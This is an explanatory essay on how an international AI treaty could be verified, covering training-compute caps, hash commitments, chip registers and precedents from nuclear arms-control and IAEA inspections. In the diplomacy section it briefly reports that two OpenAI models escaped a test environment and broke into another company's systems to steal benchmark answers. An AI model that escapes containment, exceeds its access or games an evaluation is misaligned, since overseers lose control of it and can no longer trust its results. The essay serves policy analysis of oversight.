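# Would verifying an AI treaty make AI systems easier to inspect?

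## What an AI treaty would have to check

In arms control, verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence, such as by capping the size of the models anyone may train or requiring certain safety tests before release. As of December 2026, no such treaty is in force. Researchers have still worked out in some detail what checking one would involve, because they expect states to refuse limits that they cannot check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND Corporation working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, explains that a state that holds back while its rival does not may fall behind strategically, and that for some risks its restraint would do little to reduce the danger anyway.

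Such checks might also change the technology, because a developer that must satisfy a rival state's inspectors has a motive to train and run its models in ways that are easy to verify. Whether that would make AI systems easier to inspect depends on what "inspect" means. It can mean that an outsider can account for what the chips were doing, that an outsider can repeat the computation and get the same result, or that a person can understand the model's reasoning. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

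### Weights, chips and operations

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights and a fairly short program together determine what the model produces for any input. Anyone who copies the file has the model, so developers guard it.

Training sets the weights. In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, compares its prediction of each next word fragment (a token) with the real one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and a program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running a model to get output without changing its weights. Developers use inference to serve customers, but reinforcement learning also requires a lot of it, because the model has to generate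 every attempt. A data center running inference may therefore be answering the public's questions or helping to train a stronger model, and the two can look much alike from outside.

The unit for the amount of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers estimate the cost of pretraining with a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the correction. Inference only makes the prediction, so it takes about two. By this rule, training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and the calculation counts only those.

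AI chips are processors that carry out many of these operations at once. Nvidia's H200 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. A real training run might reach 40 percent of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, 20,000 H200s would take a little under five months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Two cryptographic tools, the hash function and the commitment, let a developer put a fact on record without disclosing it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string, or to work out the file from the string. To make a commitment, the developer adds some random digits to the file, hashes the result and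 hands over the string, for example on the day training ends. If a dispute arises a year later, the developer gives the file and the random digits to a device that both sides trust, which recomputes the hash and confirms that the file is the one from that day. This check can't show that the file is accurate, because a developer can commit to a false log as easily as to an honest one.

The prover is the party whose AI activity is examined, and the verifier is the party that examines it. In a treaty between two rival states, each would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. Baker and colleagues require verification methods to work against a state determined to conceal violations, while keeping models, data and code out of the verifier's hands. Existing rules are less demanding. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific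 Advisory Board, notes that measures in the EU, the United States and China require developers to document and report on their own systems, and warns that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside verification.

### One rule, followed through four checks

Suppose that two states agree on a cap: nobody in either country may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The number is invented, but the type of rule is familiar. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training, with verification at its centre because the parties do not trust each other. (Other proposals would limit pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, instead of the operations spent.)

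Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four subgoals. Two concern declared computing, which the prover reports, and two concern computing the prover has left out.

A developer might declare that it made a model, whose weights have a certain hash, by running certain code on certain data, using 9×10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier has to establish that the model and its outputs were produced as declared. Otherwise the developer could declare a modest run while using a different model, or omit earlier training that produced the starting weights. Outputs matter to the cap because a cluster that reports inference for customers could instead be generating practice attempts for a model still being trained with reinforcement learning.

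The verifier also has to establish that the declared model, data and code have the properties the treaty requires. For a cap on FLOP, a verifier with a true account of the run has to do little more than count the operations and check that they total less than 10²⁶. The treaty would still have to specify whether inference during reinforcement learning counts toward the total, and whether a model built on an older one inherits the older one's operations. For other rules, most of the difficulty lies in establishing the required properties. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that future frontier models must be tested for how far they would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and that developers must not deploy them at large scale until they have dealt with any unmanageable risk. A verifier of that rule needs to know that the tests ran on the right model and that the reported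 scores are real.

The checks described so far cover only what the prover chose to report, and a developer could describe one run accurately and omit another. The verifier therefore has to account for all the computing in the data centres it knows about. For example, a site with 20,000 H200s could perform about 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP in a year at the rate above. If the operator declares the training run of 9×10²⁵ FLOP and another 6×10²⁵ of inference for customers, about 10²⁶ remains unexplained. That is enough to more than double the declared model's training compute and take it far over the cap. The chips may instead have stood idle, repeated work after a crash or run weather simulations, so the verifier needs evidence of what they did.

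Finally, the verifier has to satisfy itself that nobody is hiding a data centre, or a large scattered collection of linked chips, big enough for a violation. How hard this is depends heavily on the treaty's compute cap. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies 20,000 H200s for months, and an installation of that size is difficult to build unnoticed. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, 200 chips in about 25 servers could reach it in the same time. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for multiple months, so that oversight need not intrude on smaller work. Their methods would therefore not cover a cap of 10²⁴.

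The cap holds only if the verifier can do all of this, since a violator needs only one gap. But the verifier does not have to catch every violation in the act. A prover with something to hide may refuse inspections, and Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

The two most thorough studies of whether states could verify an AI treaty differ more in tone than in substance. Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent layers of evidence, drawn from chips, monitoring devices beside the chips, and people such as whistleblowers. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research and testing is done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that makes deliberately pessimistic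 assumptions, concludes that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances in technology. Some could rely on existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment that looks technically feasible but isn't yet available.

A verifiable cap might still be a poor one. Baker and colleagues say explicitly that proving a run's size would leave open whether limiting size addresses the danger that worried the parties. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, so a cap fixed in FLOP would allow more capable systems over time unless the parties revised it.

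### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The most prominent call for tools of this kind came from inside the AI industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed a breach. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a benchmark.

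The blogger thezvi reprinted the full statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It ends with a single, narrow request that the US government "support an international effort" to develop technical and governmental tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated" refers to AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The statement contains no call for an immediate slowdown, a cap or a treaty. It also names no partner country and does not contain the word "verification".

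Signatories and observers made that connection themselves. Nolan reports that, according to experts, no company can credibly slow down alone, and the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that let someone verify that a slowdown is happening. Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, wrote of the need for "credible, verifiable international coordination". The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, later recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

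How well the statement represents the industry is debatable. By one count that thezvi quotes, signatories made up about 4 percent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI arm, and nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, though senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" let the public think of today's security lapses when signatories mean the end of human control. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and thought it was worth accepting to get so many signatures.

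Talks between governments have so far dealt with exchanging information. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that on 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, and the American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. Within the week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident". She also quotes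 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, as insisting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Each government decides what to send through an incident channel. In terms of the four subgoals, the channel could deliver declarations, but it would give neither side a way to test them.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged closer coordination against AI's safety risks, so that AI always remains under human control. President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved,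 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report mentions no such agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work. The promise is also hard to check with the methods above, because an audit of training runs would reveal little about whether an officer in the chain of command approved a strike.

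The US and China are still at odds over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders were few because the country was building its own. American sales records could help verifiers of any future cap look for hidden data centres, but they would not cover chips made in China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

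Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit organisation, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors. It examines how to turn broad aims of AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check, and sets out three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. This division looks similar to one in the United Nations brief, which distinguishes between audits by institutions, software records that are difficult to falsify, and hardware that attests to what a developer did.

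The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong objects that when an American company certifies its own model as safe, outsiders can learn little about who assessed it, and that the standards come largely from American institutions. Verification equipment that only one side had designed and tested would invite the same objection. Shih and colleagues describe mechanisms of varying maturity, and say that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and work with the authorities and companies concerned.

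## The argument that inspection changes design, and the record of earlier treaties

Inspectors could verify an AI treaty by adding meters and seals to data centres without otherwise changing them. The AI systems themselves would become easier to inspect only if developers built them differently and the treaty rewarded design changes that help inspectors.

### Three meanings of "inspectable"

An AI system is accountable if an outsider can establish how many operations its operator ran on the chips, when, and for which declared job. A computation is reproducible if an outsider with the same inputs can repeat it and get the same result. A developer can make a whole training run reproducible without making a finished model's individual answers reproducible, or the reverse. A model is intelligible if a person can understand why it produces its outputs well enough to predict what it will do in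 cases nobody has tried.

Suppose a sealed data centre has a trustworthy meter on every chip, and the meters show that one training job used 9×10²⁵ FLOP. That accounts for the computation, but nobody can repeat the job and get the same weights if the developer did not save the order in which the program read the data, or the random numbers it drew.

If a developer publishes a model's weights and code, along with software that performs every calculation in a fixed order, anyone with the right chips can reproduce the model's answers. Outsiders still can't tell what else the developer's chips were used for, so its computing is not accountable. Reproducing an answer also doesn't explain why the model gave it.

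A model can also be intelligible even when nobody can check how it was made. For example, a bank might approve loans using five yes-or-no questions. Anyone can read the questions and see why an applicant was rejected. But if a program derived them years ago from records the bank has since deleted, on a computer nobody can now identify, nobody can repeat the derivation or account for the computing behind it.

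A treaty would reward only the kind of inspectability that its rules require. To check compliance with a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a verifier has to count operations, and re-running parts of the training may help confirm the count. Understanding the model's reasoning would not help with this check, so a developer could comply fully even if nobody understood the model.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that verification would change AI design rests on five premises. Researchers have argued in print for one of them, that agreement depends on verification. The other four are added here because the conclusion needs them.

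1. States will accept only those limits on AI that they can verify.
2. Being verified brings developers something they want.
3. Some ways of building and running AI are cheaper to verify than others.
4. What a developer saves on verification by choosing such a design exceeds what the design loses in performance.
5. Developers will adapt their designs before verifiers adapt their tools.

The conclusion requires all five premises to be true. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent. The premises are not really independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly doubt accumulates over several plausible steps.

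The need for verification has the most support. *Verification for International AI Governance* likens an unverifiable deal to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by cooperating but neither can rely on the other to do so. Its historical example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which became possible after negotiators found new ways to verify missiles. It estimates that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. But when states can't check an activity, they can also leave it out of the agreement, as they did in the test-ban talks of 1963, described below. They also make some promises without any means of checking them, as Trump and Xi apparently did in November on military decisions. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint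 where none exists.

Depending on the treaty, verified developers might get permission to train a large model, access to foreign customers, or assurance that their rivals are holding back too. But a treaty binds states, so the state may get the benefits while the developer bears the expense and the risk of exposure. A leading developer has particular reason to be wary. Daley considers an agreement under which two countries would declare large training runs in advance, and argues that if a big enough lead brought a lasting advantage, the leader would have no incentive to take part.

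Some designs seem easier to verify than others, and nuclear inspectors call the relative ease of applying safeguards at a plant its "safeguardability". But design may have little effect on the total effort of verification. Searching for hidden data centres takes the same work whatever the declared ones are running, and so does persuading both sides to trust the measuring equipment. The tests of compute accounting, training records, attestation and output checking, covered later, give some idea of how much the choice of design matters.

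Whether the saving exceeds the loss in performance depends partly on who pays for the inspections. Let V₁ be the yearly cost of verifying the design a developer prefers, V₂ the cost of verifying an easier one, s the share of verification costs that the developer pays, and L the yearly cost of the easier design's poorer performance. Switching pays only if

s × (V₁ − V₂) > L

Suppose verification costs $100 million a year for the design a developer prefers and $40 million for one that is easier to verify, but the easier design wastes 5 percent of a billion-dollar computing budget. A developer that pays the full cost of verification would save $60 million and lose $50 million by switching, so it switches. If the inspectorate pays half, the developer would save only $30 million, so it keeps its preferred design. These numbers are invented, and they leave out what may be the largest objection,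 which is that a 5 percent delay could matter far more to a developer in a close race than the price of the wasted computing. Measurements of how much slower the easily verified training and serving methods run will help show how serious this objection is.

Verifiers may also solve the problem themselves with better instruments, before developers change their systems. The scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* has two parts. The parties would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, and they would use a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run computations without revealing private information. Under such a scheme, a developer could keep much the same model and training method. However, AI developers release new models several times a year, while a nuclear plant may run for fifty years, so AI developers have many more chances to adapt their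 designs. The most relevant evidence here is on attestation and on monitoring devices beside the chips.

Developers might also choose easily inspected designs for their own reasons. For example, a training run is easier to debug if engineers can repeat it exactly. A shift toward reproducible training after a treaty would therefore not prove that the treaty caused it.

Nobody can yet observe how developers would respond to an AI treaty. But some states have been subject to arms control and nuclear inspection for decades, and some of the treaty texts and engineering guidance show what those states were willing to redesign.

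### The test ban that left out underground tests

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, including those underground. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Daley writes that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year and the Americans were asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

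As a rough illustration of the difference between three and seven inspections, suppose that 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and that five of them are secret tests. Suppose also that inspectors choose sites at random and recognise a test whenever they visit one. They would have a 28 percent chance of catching at least one test with three visits, and about 55 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious sites, but they still could not be certain of catching a violator. In Daley's view, neither government got its number from a technical expert, and each made a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. Each visit would also have given the inspecting side a chance to spy, an early instance of the trade-off between transparency and security.

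The negotiators failed to agree on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests, the only kind that would have required intrusive inspection. Both countries continued testing underground, where tests were hardest for outsiders to observe, and nobody redesigned a weapon or a test site to make it easier to inspect.

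The difficulty of verification narrowed the treaty and pushed the remaining activity out of sight. An AI treaty could have a similar effect if it covered large data centres and left out whatever the parties found hardest to check.

### Bombers and missile silos under SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 during 1981. Neither country ratified it, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both honoured its terms until 1986. The treaty gave inspectors no right to visit, so each side checked the other from a distance, largely with satellites and listening posts.

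A satellite can count bombers but can't show whether a particular bomber is equipped to launch long-range cruise missiles, so the SALT II treaty (1979) counted aircraft by type. Once a country equipped one aircraft of a type for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres, all aircraft of that type counted as carriers unless the others were visibly different.

The negotiators defined two standards for observable differences between aircraft. A "functionally related observable difference" had to indicate that an aircraft could not perform the mission in question, as the lack of a bomb bay might. A more lenient standard applied to cruise-missile carriers of bomber types already in service or development, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95. Any externally observable difference was enough for these, even one that did not affect what the aircraft could carry.

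The US Air Force planned to convert 105 of its B-52G bombers into cruise-missile carriers and leave 67 as ordinary bombers, so treaty observers needed a way to tell them apart. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a letter from Congress's auditors to the Secretary of Defense, describes the marker the United States chose, a streamlined fairing called a strakelet where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. The strakelets were also useful to the aircraft, because they housed larger air inlets for cooling its systems, including those that supported the missiles.

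The plan for the newer B-52H made much less sense. The Air Force intended to convert all 96 of them and put strakelets on each, at a cost of $35 million, or about $365,000 per aircraft. But converting them all would leave no ordinary B-52H to confuse with a carrier. The B-52H's larger engines already set it apart from other B-52s, and the Soviet side had recognised that difference during the treaty negotiations. Air Force engineers confirmed that the aircraft did not need the strakelets for cooling. GAO recommended that the Air Force install none until the Secretary of Defense was satisfied that they were necessary, and suggested that a special marking might be enough if the treaty required anything at all.

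This is the clearest case of a verification rule changing the shape of a machine. The timing helped, because neither government had any bombers equipped with long-range cruise missiles when the two drew up their figures for the treaty. The Air Force could therefore add the strakelet during conversion work that it was going to do anyway. The strakelet made the B-52 easier to account for, but it showed observers only which category the aircraft belonged to, not how its missiles worked.

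The Soviet Union promised to alter 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as tankers, so that observers could see that the planes were unable to serve as heavy bombers. It had to do this within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force.

Missiles raised a similar problem. Some carried several warheads that could each hit a separate target, known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The treaty limited each side to 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be for land-based intercontinental missiles. A satellite photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads are inside, so the negotiators relied on flight tests, which the other side could monitor. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the country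 had also tested it with a single warhead. Every launcher of a type developed and tested for missiles with MIRVs also counted toward the limits.

The counting rule gave countries a reason to make their launchers distinguishable. A country that kept a single-warhead missile in a launcher of a multiple-warhead type used up part of its multiple-warhead allowance without having a multiple-warhead missile there. It could avoid this by building launchers that looked different. The treaty required any launcher built or converted after it entered into force to show from the outside which kind of missile it held, but exempted building programmes already under way. For two Soviet missile areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the parties agreed to count every launcher as a multiple-warhead one, which required no construction.

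The rule changed how existing silos were counted, and their owner lost part of its allowance instead of money. It is the best support in the arms-control record for the premise that some designs are easier to verify than others, and it shows how negotiators can make the owner bear the burden of a confusing design. A comparable rule for AI would count any cluster capable of training a large model as if it were doing so, unless the operator had built it in a way that visibly ruled that out. An operator might then choose a less flexible cluster.

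SALT II also prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded verification, including shelters over missile silos. Although the treaty constrained future weapons, its ban on concealment did not oblige either superpower to change how it already built and maintained them: the ban "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

### Missile test data under START I

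During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel flow to its engineers on the ground. The other country can pick up this telemetry and use it to estimate how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. SALT II allowed each country to encrypt the signals except when doing so impeded verification, but the two countries could disagree about what counted as impeding.

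START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, set more exact limits. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that the country conducting a test had to hand over tapes of all the telemetry it broadcast, along with the information needed to read them. That information included the data layout, the encoding methods, and the factors for converting the numbers related to acceleration and warhead release into physical values. The testing country also had to supply the missile's acceleration profile, demonstrate the playback equipment, and give the other side an opportunity to acquire it.

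Apart from retired missile types, each country could still use encryption in up to two test flights a year of one existing type, and had to stay with that type until it retired it. In those flights, it could encrypt only data about the front section, and only after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. It could never encrypt data on how the stages worked.

A country could also keep measurements from foreign monitors by recording them inside a warhead's reentry vehicle and recovering the recording after landing. The protocol allowed such recording only during the part of reentry when a layer of charged gas surrounds the vehicle and blocks radio signals. Where possible, the vehicle had to broadcast its measurements before and after that period so that the monitoring side could compare the tapes with what it had received itself.

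The American Minuteman II, which was designed to record reentry-vehicle data in this way throughout the flight, got an exemption. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that redesigning such a mature system would be difficult and expensive. Neither country had to fit a transmitter to a reentry vehicle just to make the required broadcasts, and neither had to take any particular measurement. If a test produced no relevant measurements, the country could base its acceleration profile on engineering estimates.

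START I therefore changed what engineers did with their data far more than it changed their missiles. The commentary lists no price for handling the tapes, and the parties probably gave up more in information than in money. These rules come closer to reproducibility than any others in the arms-control record, because a foreign analyst with the tapes and the conversion factors could calculate the acceleration independently and compare it with the declared profile. The negotiators achieved this with existing missiles by regulating records and encryption. A verifier who wants to re-run part of an AI training job might likewise gain more from rules about record-keeping than from any change to the model.

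### Nuclear plants designed with inspectors in mind

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It encourages designers to plan for inspection from the start, a practice called "safeguards by design". *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) describes this as a voluntary practice that adds nothing to a state's obligations. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must give the IAEA design information as soon as they authorise a new plant. *Supporting Nuclear Growth Through Safeguards by Design* (Poirier, Whitlock and colleagues) notes that the companies that design and sell the plants have no such legal duty.

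Many of the changes inspectors need are mundane, such as brackets for cameras, conduits for cables, cabinets for instruments, reliable power, and places to attach seals. Whitlock writes that such features typically add little to the cost if designers include them early, but that retrofitting them to a finished design or building is significantly more expensive. Idaho National Laboratory refers to costly past retrofits of nuclear facilities for safeguards. *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design* (Bjornard, Bean and colleagues, 2010) reproduces a US Department of Energy estimate that decisions made by the end of conceptual design commit a project to about 70 percent of its lifetime costs.

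The IAEA also recommends changes to the plant itself. One of its guides covers plants that enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most modern plants do this by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which are connected by pipes into groups called cascades. Reactor fuel needs only low enrichment, but an operator could misuse the same plant to make highly enriched uranium for weapons. The guide, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), advises designers to keep pipes visible, minimise the number of places where material can enter or leave, and avoid valves on pipes that run through inaccessible spaces.

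Some of this advice also helps the operator. Uranium that sticks to the inside of pipes is a loss to the business and a gap in the inspectors' accounts, so both sides want fewer sharp corners and dead ends. One can't credit inspection alone for such changes. In other cases, the two sides' interests conflict. The guide says that a flexible plant may be easier to operate but harder to verify, because inspectors have to establish which of its many configurations is in use. It advises designers to find the best balance but doesn't quantify the loss from reduced flexibility. Even the field with the most experience therefore provides no clear support for the premise that savings on verification exceed losses in performance.

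Bjornard and colleagues found a reason designers might not reach the best balance on their own. An owner could spend more on construction to reduce later inspection costs, but part of the saving would go to the IAEA, and they found that owners had no motivation to count the IAEA's costs. In the formula above, this means s is well below one. Sharing instruments could save both sides money, but the IAEA must be able to reach its conclusions independently of the operator, and its policy at the time restricted joint use.

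Actual cases are harder to find than advice, but Whitlock describes two. Canada's CANDU reactors refuel while running, so inspectors cannot physically check the fuel from when it enters the core until it reaches the storage pool. Starting in the late 1970s, engineers developed monitors that detect fuel leaving the core and counters that record each bundle, and made them part of the standard plant design. The plant gained instruments, but the reactor still refuelled at full power. That counts against the premise that developers adapt their designs before verifiers adapt their tools.

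The other case is Japan's Rokkasho plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. It was the first commercial-scale plant of its type in a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory called it the largest challenge the IAEA had faced in implementing safeguards. From the late 1980s, the IAEA, the operator and the Japanese authorities developed the inspection system alongside the plant's design and construction. They built in automatic monitoring and sampling, and some equipment that the operator and inspectors share. Inspection shaped the plant from an early stage, but this took years of cooperation with a willing state, which paid for some of the research. Two rivals checking each other's data centres might not cooperate in this way.

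### Inspectors in the enrichment halls

Access to the centrifuge halls was much more contentious. Owners regarded their centrifuge designs as commercial and national secrets, and anyone who learned them might be able to build their own plant. In PNNL's oral history *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an IAEA negotiator recalls an early attempt to inspect the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. The staff refused the inspectors entry. The inspectors could look around outside, but from there they could not rule out that the plant was diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level.

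Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, reports that disputes of this kind delayed a standard approach to centrifuge plants for more than a decade. The project that produced one in the early 1980s brought together the United States, Japan, Australia and the three countries that jointly owned the Almelo technology: the Netherlands, Britain and West Germany. The IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, also took part. The three partners also disagreed among themselves, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo.

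Under the compromise, inspectors may enter the halls without warning, but only a limited number of times, to look for altered pipework and undeclared places to feed in or withdraw gas. The first change was therefore to the rules for visitors, and it involved more than ten years of delay. Later IAEA guidance applied the compromise to the buildings themselves. It suggests that operators lay out fixed inspection routes, from which inspectors can see the pipes they need to trace but not the proprietary technology. Where it isn't practical to protect a secret by keeping inspectors out of an area, the operator may use curtains or covers.

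An inspector who follows such a route can determine whether the plant's layout matches its declared purpose without learning how the centrifuges work. The owners accepted accountability only on condition that the technology stayed unintelligible to outsiders. AI companies with valuable training methods would have strong reason to ask for the same. If they got it, successful verification could reward designs that hide how a model works while revealing how much computing went into it.

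Since then, the inspectors have done much of the adapting. In 1996 they began taking environmental samples inside the halls, which can reveal uranium enriched beyond the declared level. At some plants they now use what the IAEA calls a mailbox. The operator records each movement of a uranium cylinder soon after it happens, cannot later withdraw the record, and holds the cylinder for a set time in case the inspectors choose to check it. Because the operator commits to its figures before it knows which cylinders will be checked, the inspectors can get the same assurance from fewer days on site. The mailbox needed no change to the centrifuges, but instruments still have to fit the plant. Some approved equipment works only on pipes above a certain diameter, and by the time of the IAEA's 2019 guide, the Capenhurst plant in Britain had removed its continuous enrichment monitor and was waiting for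 a replacement.

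## Compute accounting: counting chips, operations and electricity

A verifier can calculate the size of a declared training run both from the model and from the chips, then check whether the two figures agree. Compute accounting extends this comparison to every job on every known chip.

### Sizing a training run

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 100 billion weights (also called parameters) on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

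6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The correction takes about twice as many operations as the prediction because it involves two calculations, each about as large as the prediction. The program works backward through the model, and at each layer it calculates how the weights should change and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer.

The hardware figure is the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran and the number of useful operations each performed per second. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ a second. The declared run would take 2.25 million seconds, or about 26 days.

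Inspectors can count chips and confirm dates, but they can't read a chip's useful speed off a label. Useful speed is the chip's rated speed multiplied by its utilisation, the share of the rated speed that the job achieved. If the rated speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second, the developer's declared figures imply a utilisation of 40 percent. The same chips would perform 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations in those 26 days at 30 percent, and 1.1 × 10²⁵ at 50 percent. A verifier who knows utilisation only to within ten percentage points can't tell the declared run from one a quarter larger.

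The two figures can also differ when the developer is honest. Training programs often calculate some intermediate results twice to save memory, and a cluster repeats work after a crash, so the chips perform more operations than the rule of thumb predicts. A treaty has to specify which count it limits. It also has to account for number formats, because chips run faster when they store each number with fewer digits. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

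Under existing law, developers estimate their own training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines accept an estimate based on either the hardware or the model's architecture. The rule of thumb puts the run above just under that threshold, but the hardware estimate would put it just over if the records indicated 45 percent utilisation instead of 40. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

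### Registers and thresholds

A hardware estimate depends on an accurate list of the hardware. A chip register records who holds each AI chip and where, and inspectors can compare it with a random sample of the chips on site. Suppose an operator has secretly moved 200 chips out of a data centre that should hold 10,000. If inspectors ask to see 150 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have about a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one that is missing. At the speed above, the 200 missing chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under five months.

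The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would limit the training of any model to 10²⁴ FLOP. To build the register, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips through a supply chain of only a few companies. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the limit is set in H100-equivalents so that the rule also covers other makers' chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or have connections between machines that total more than 25 gigabits a second.

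The limit on unmonitored clusters helps enforce the limits on training, because a small cluster takes a long time to do a prohibited amount of computation. The times in this table assume 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

| Size of run | Rule in the draft agreement | Time an unmonitored cluster would need |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Governments report the run in advance, the coalition monitors it, and developers use only approved methods | 18 days |
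| Above 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may do this much further training on a model after its pretraining, or on any model older than the agreement | 6 months |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train a model at this scale | 5 years |

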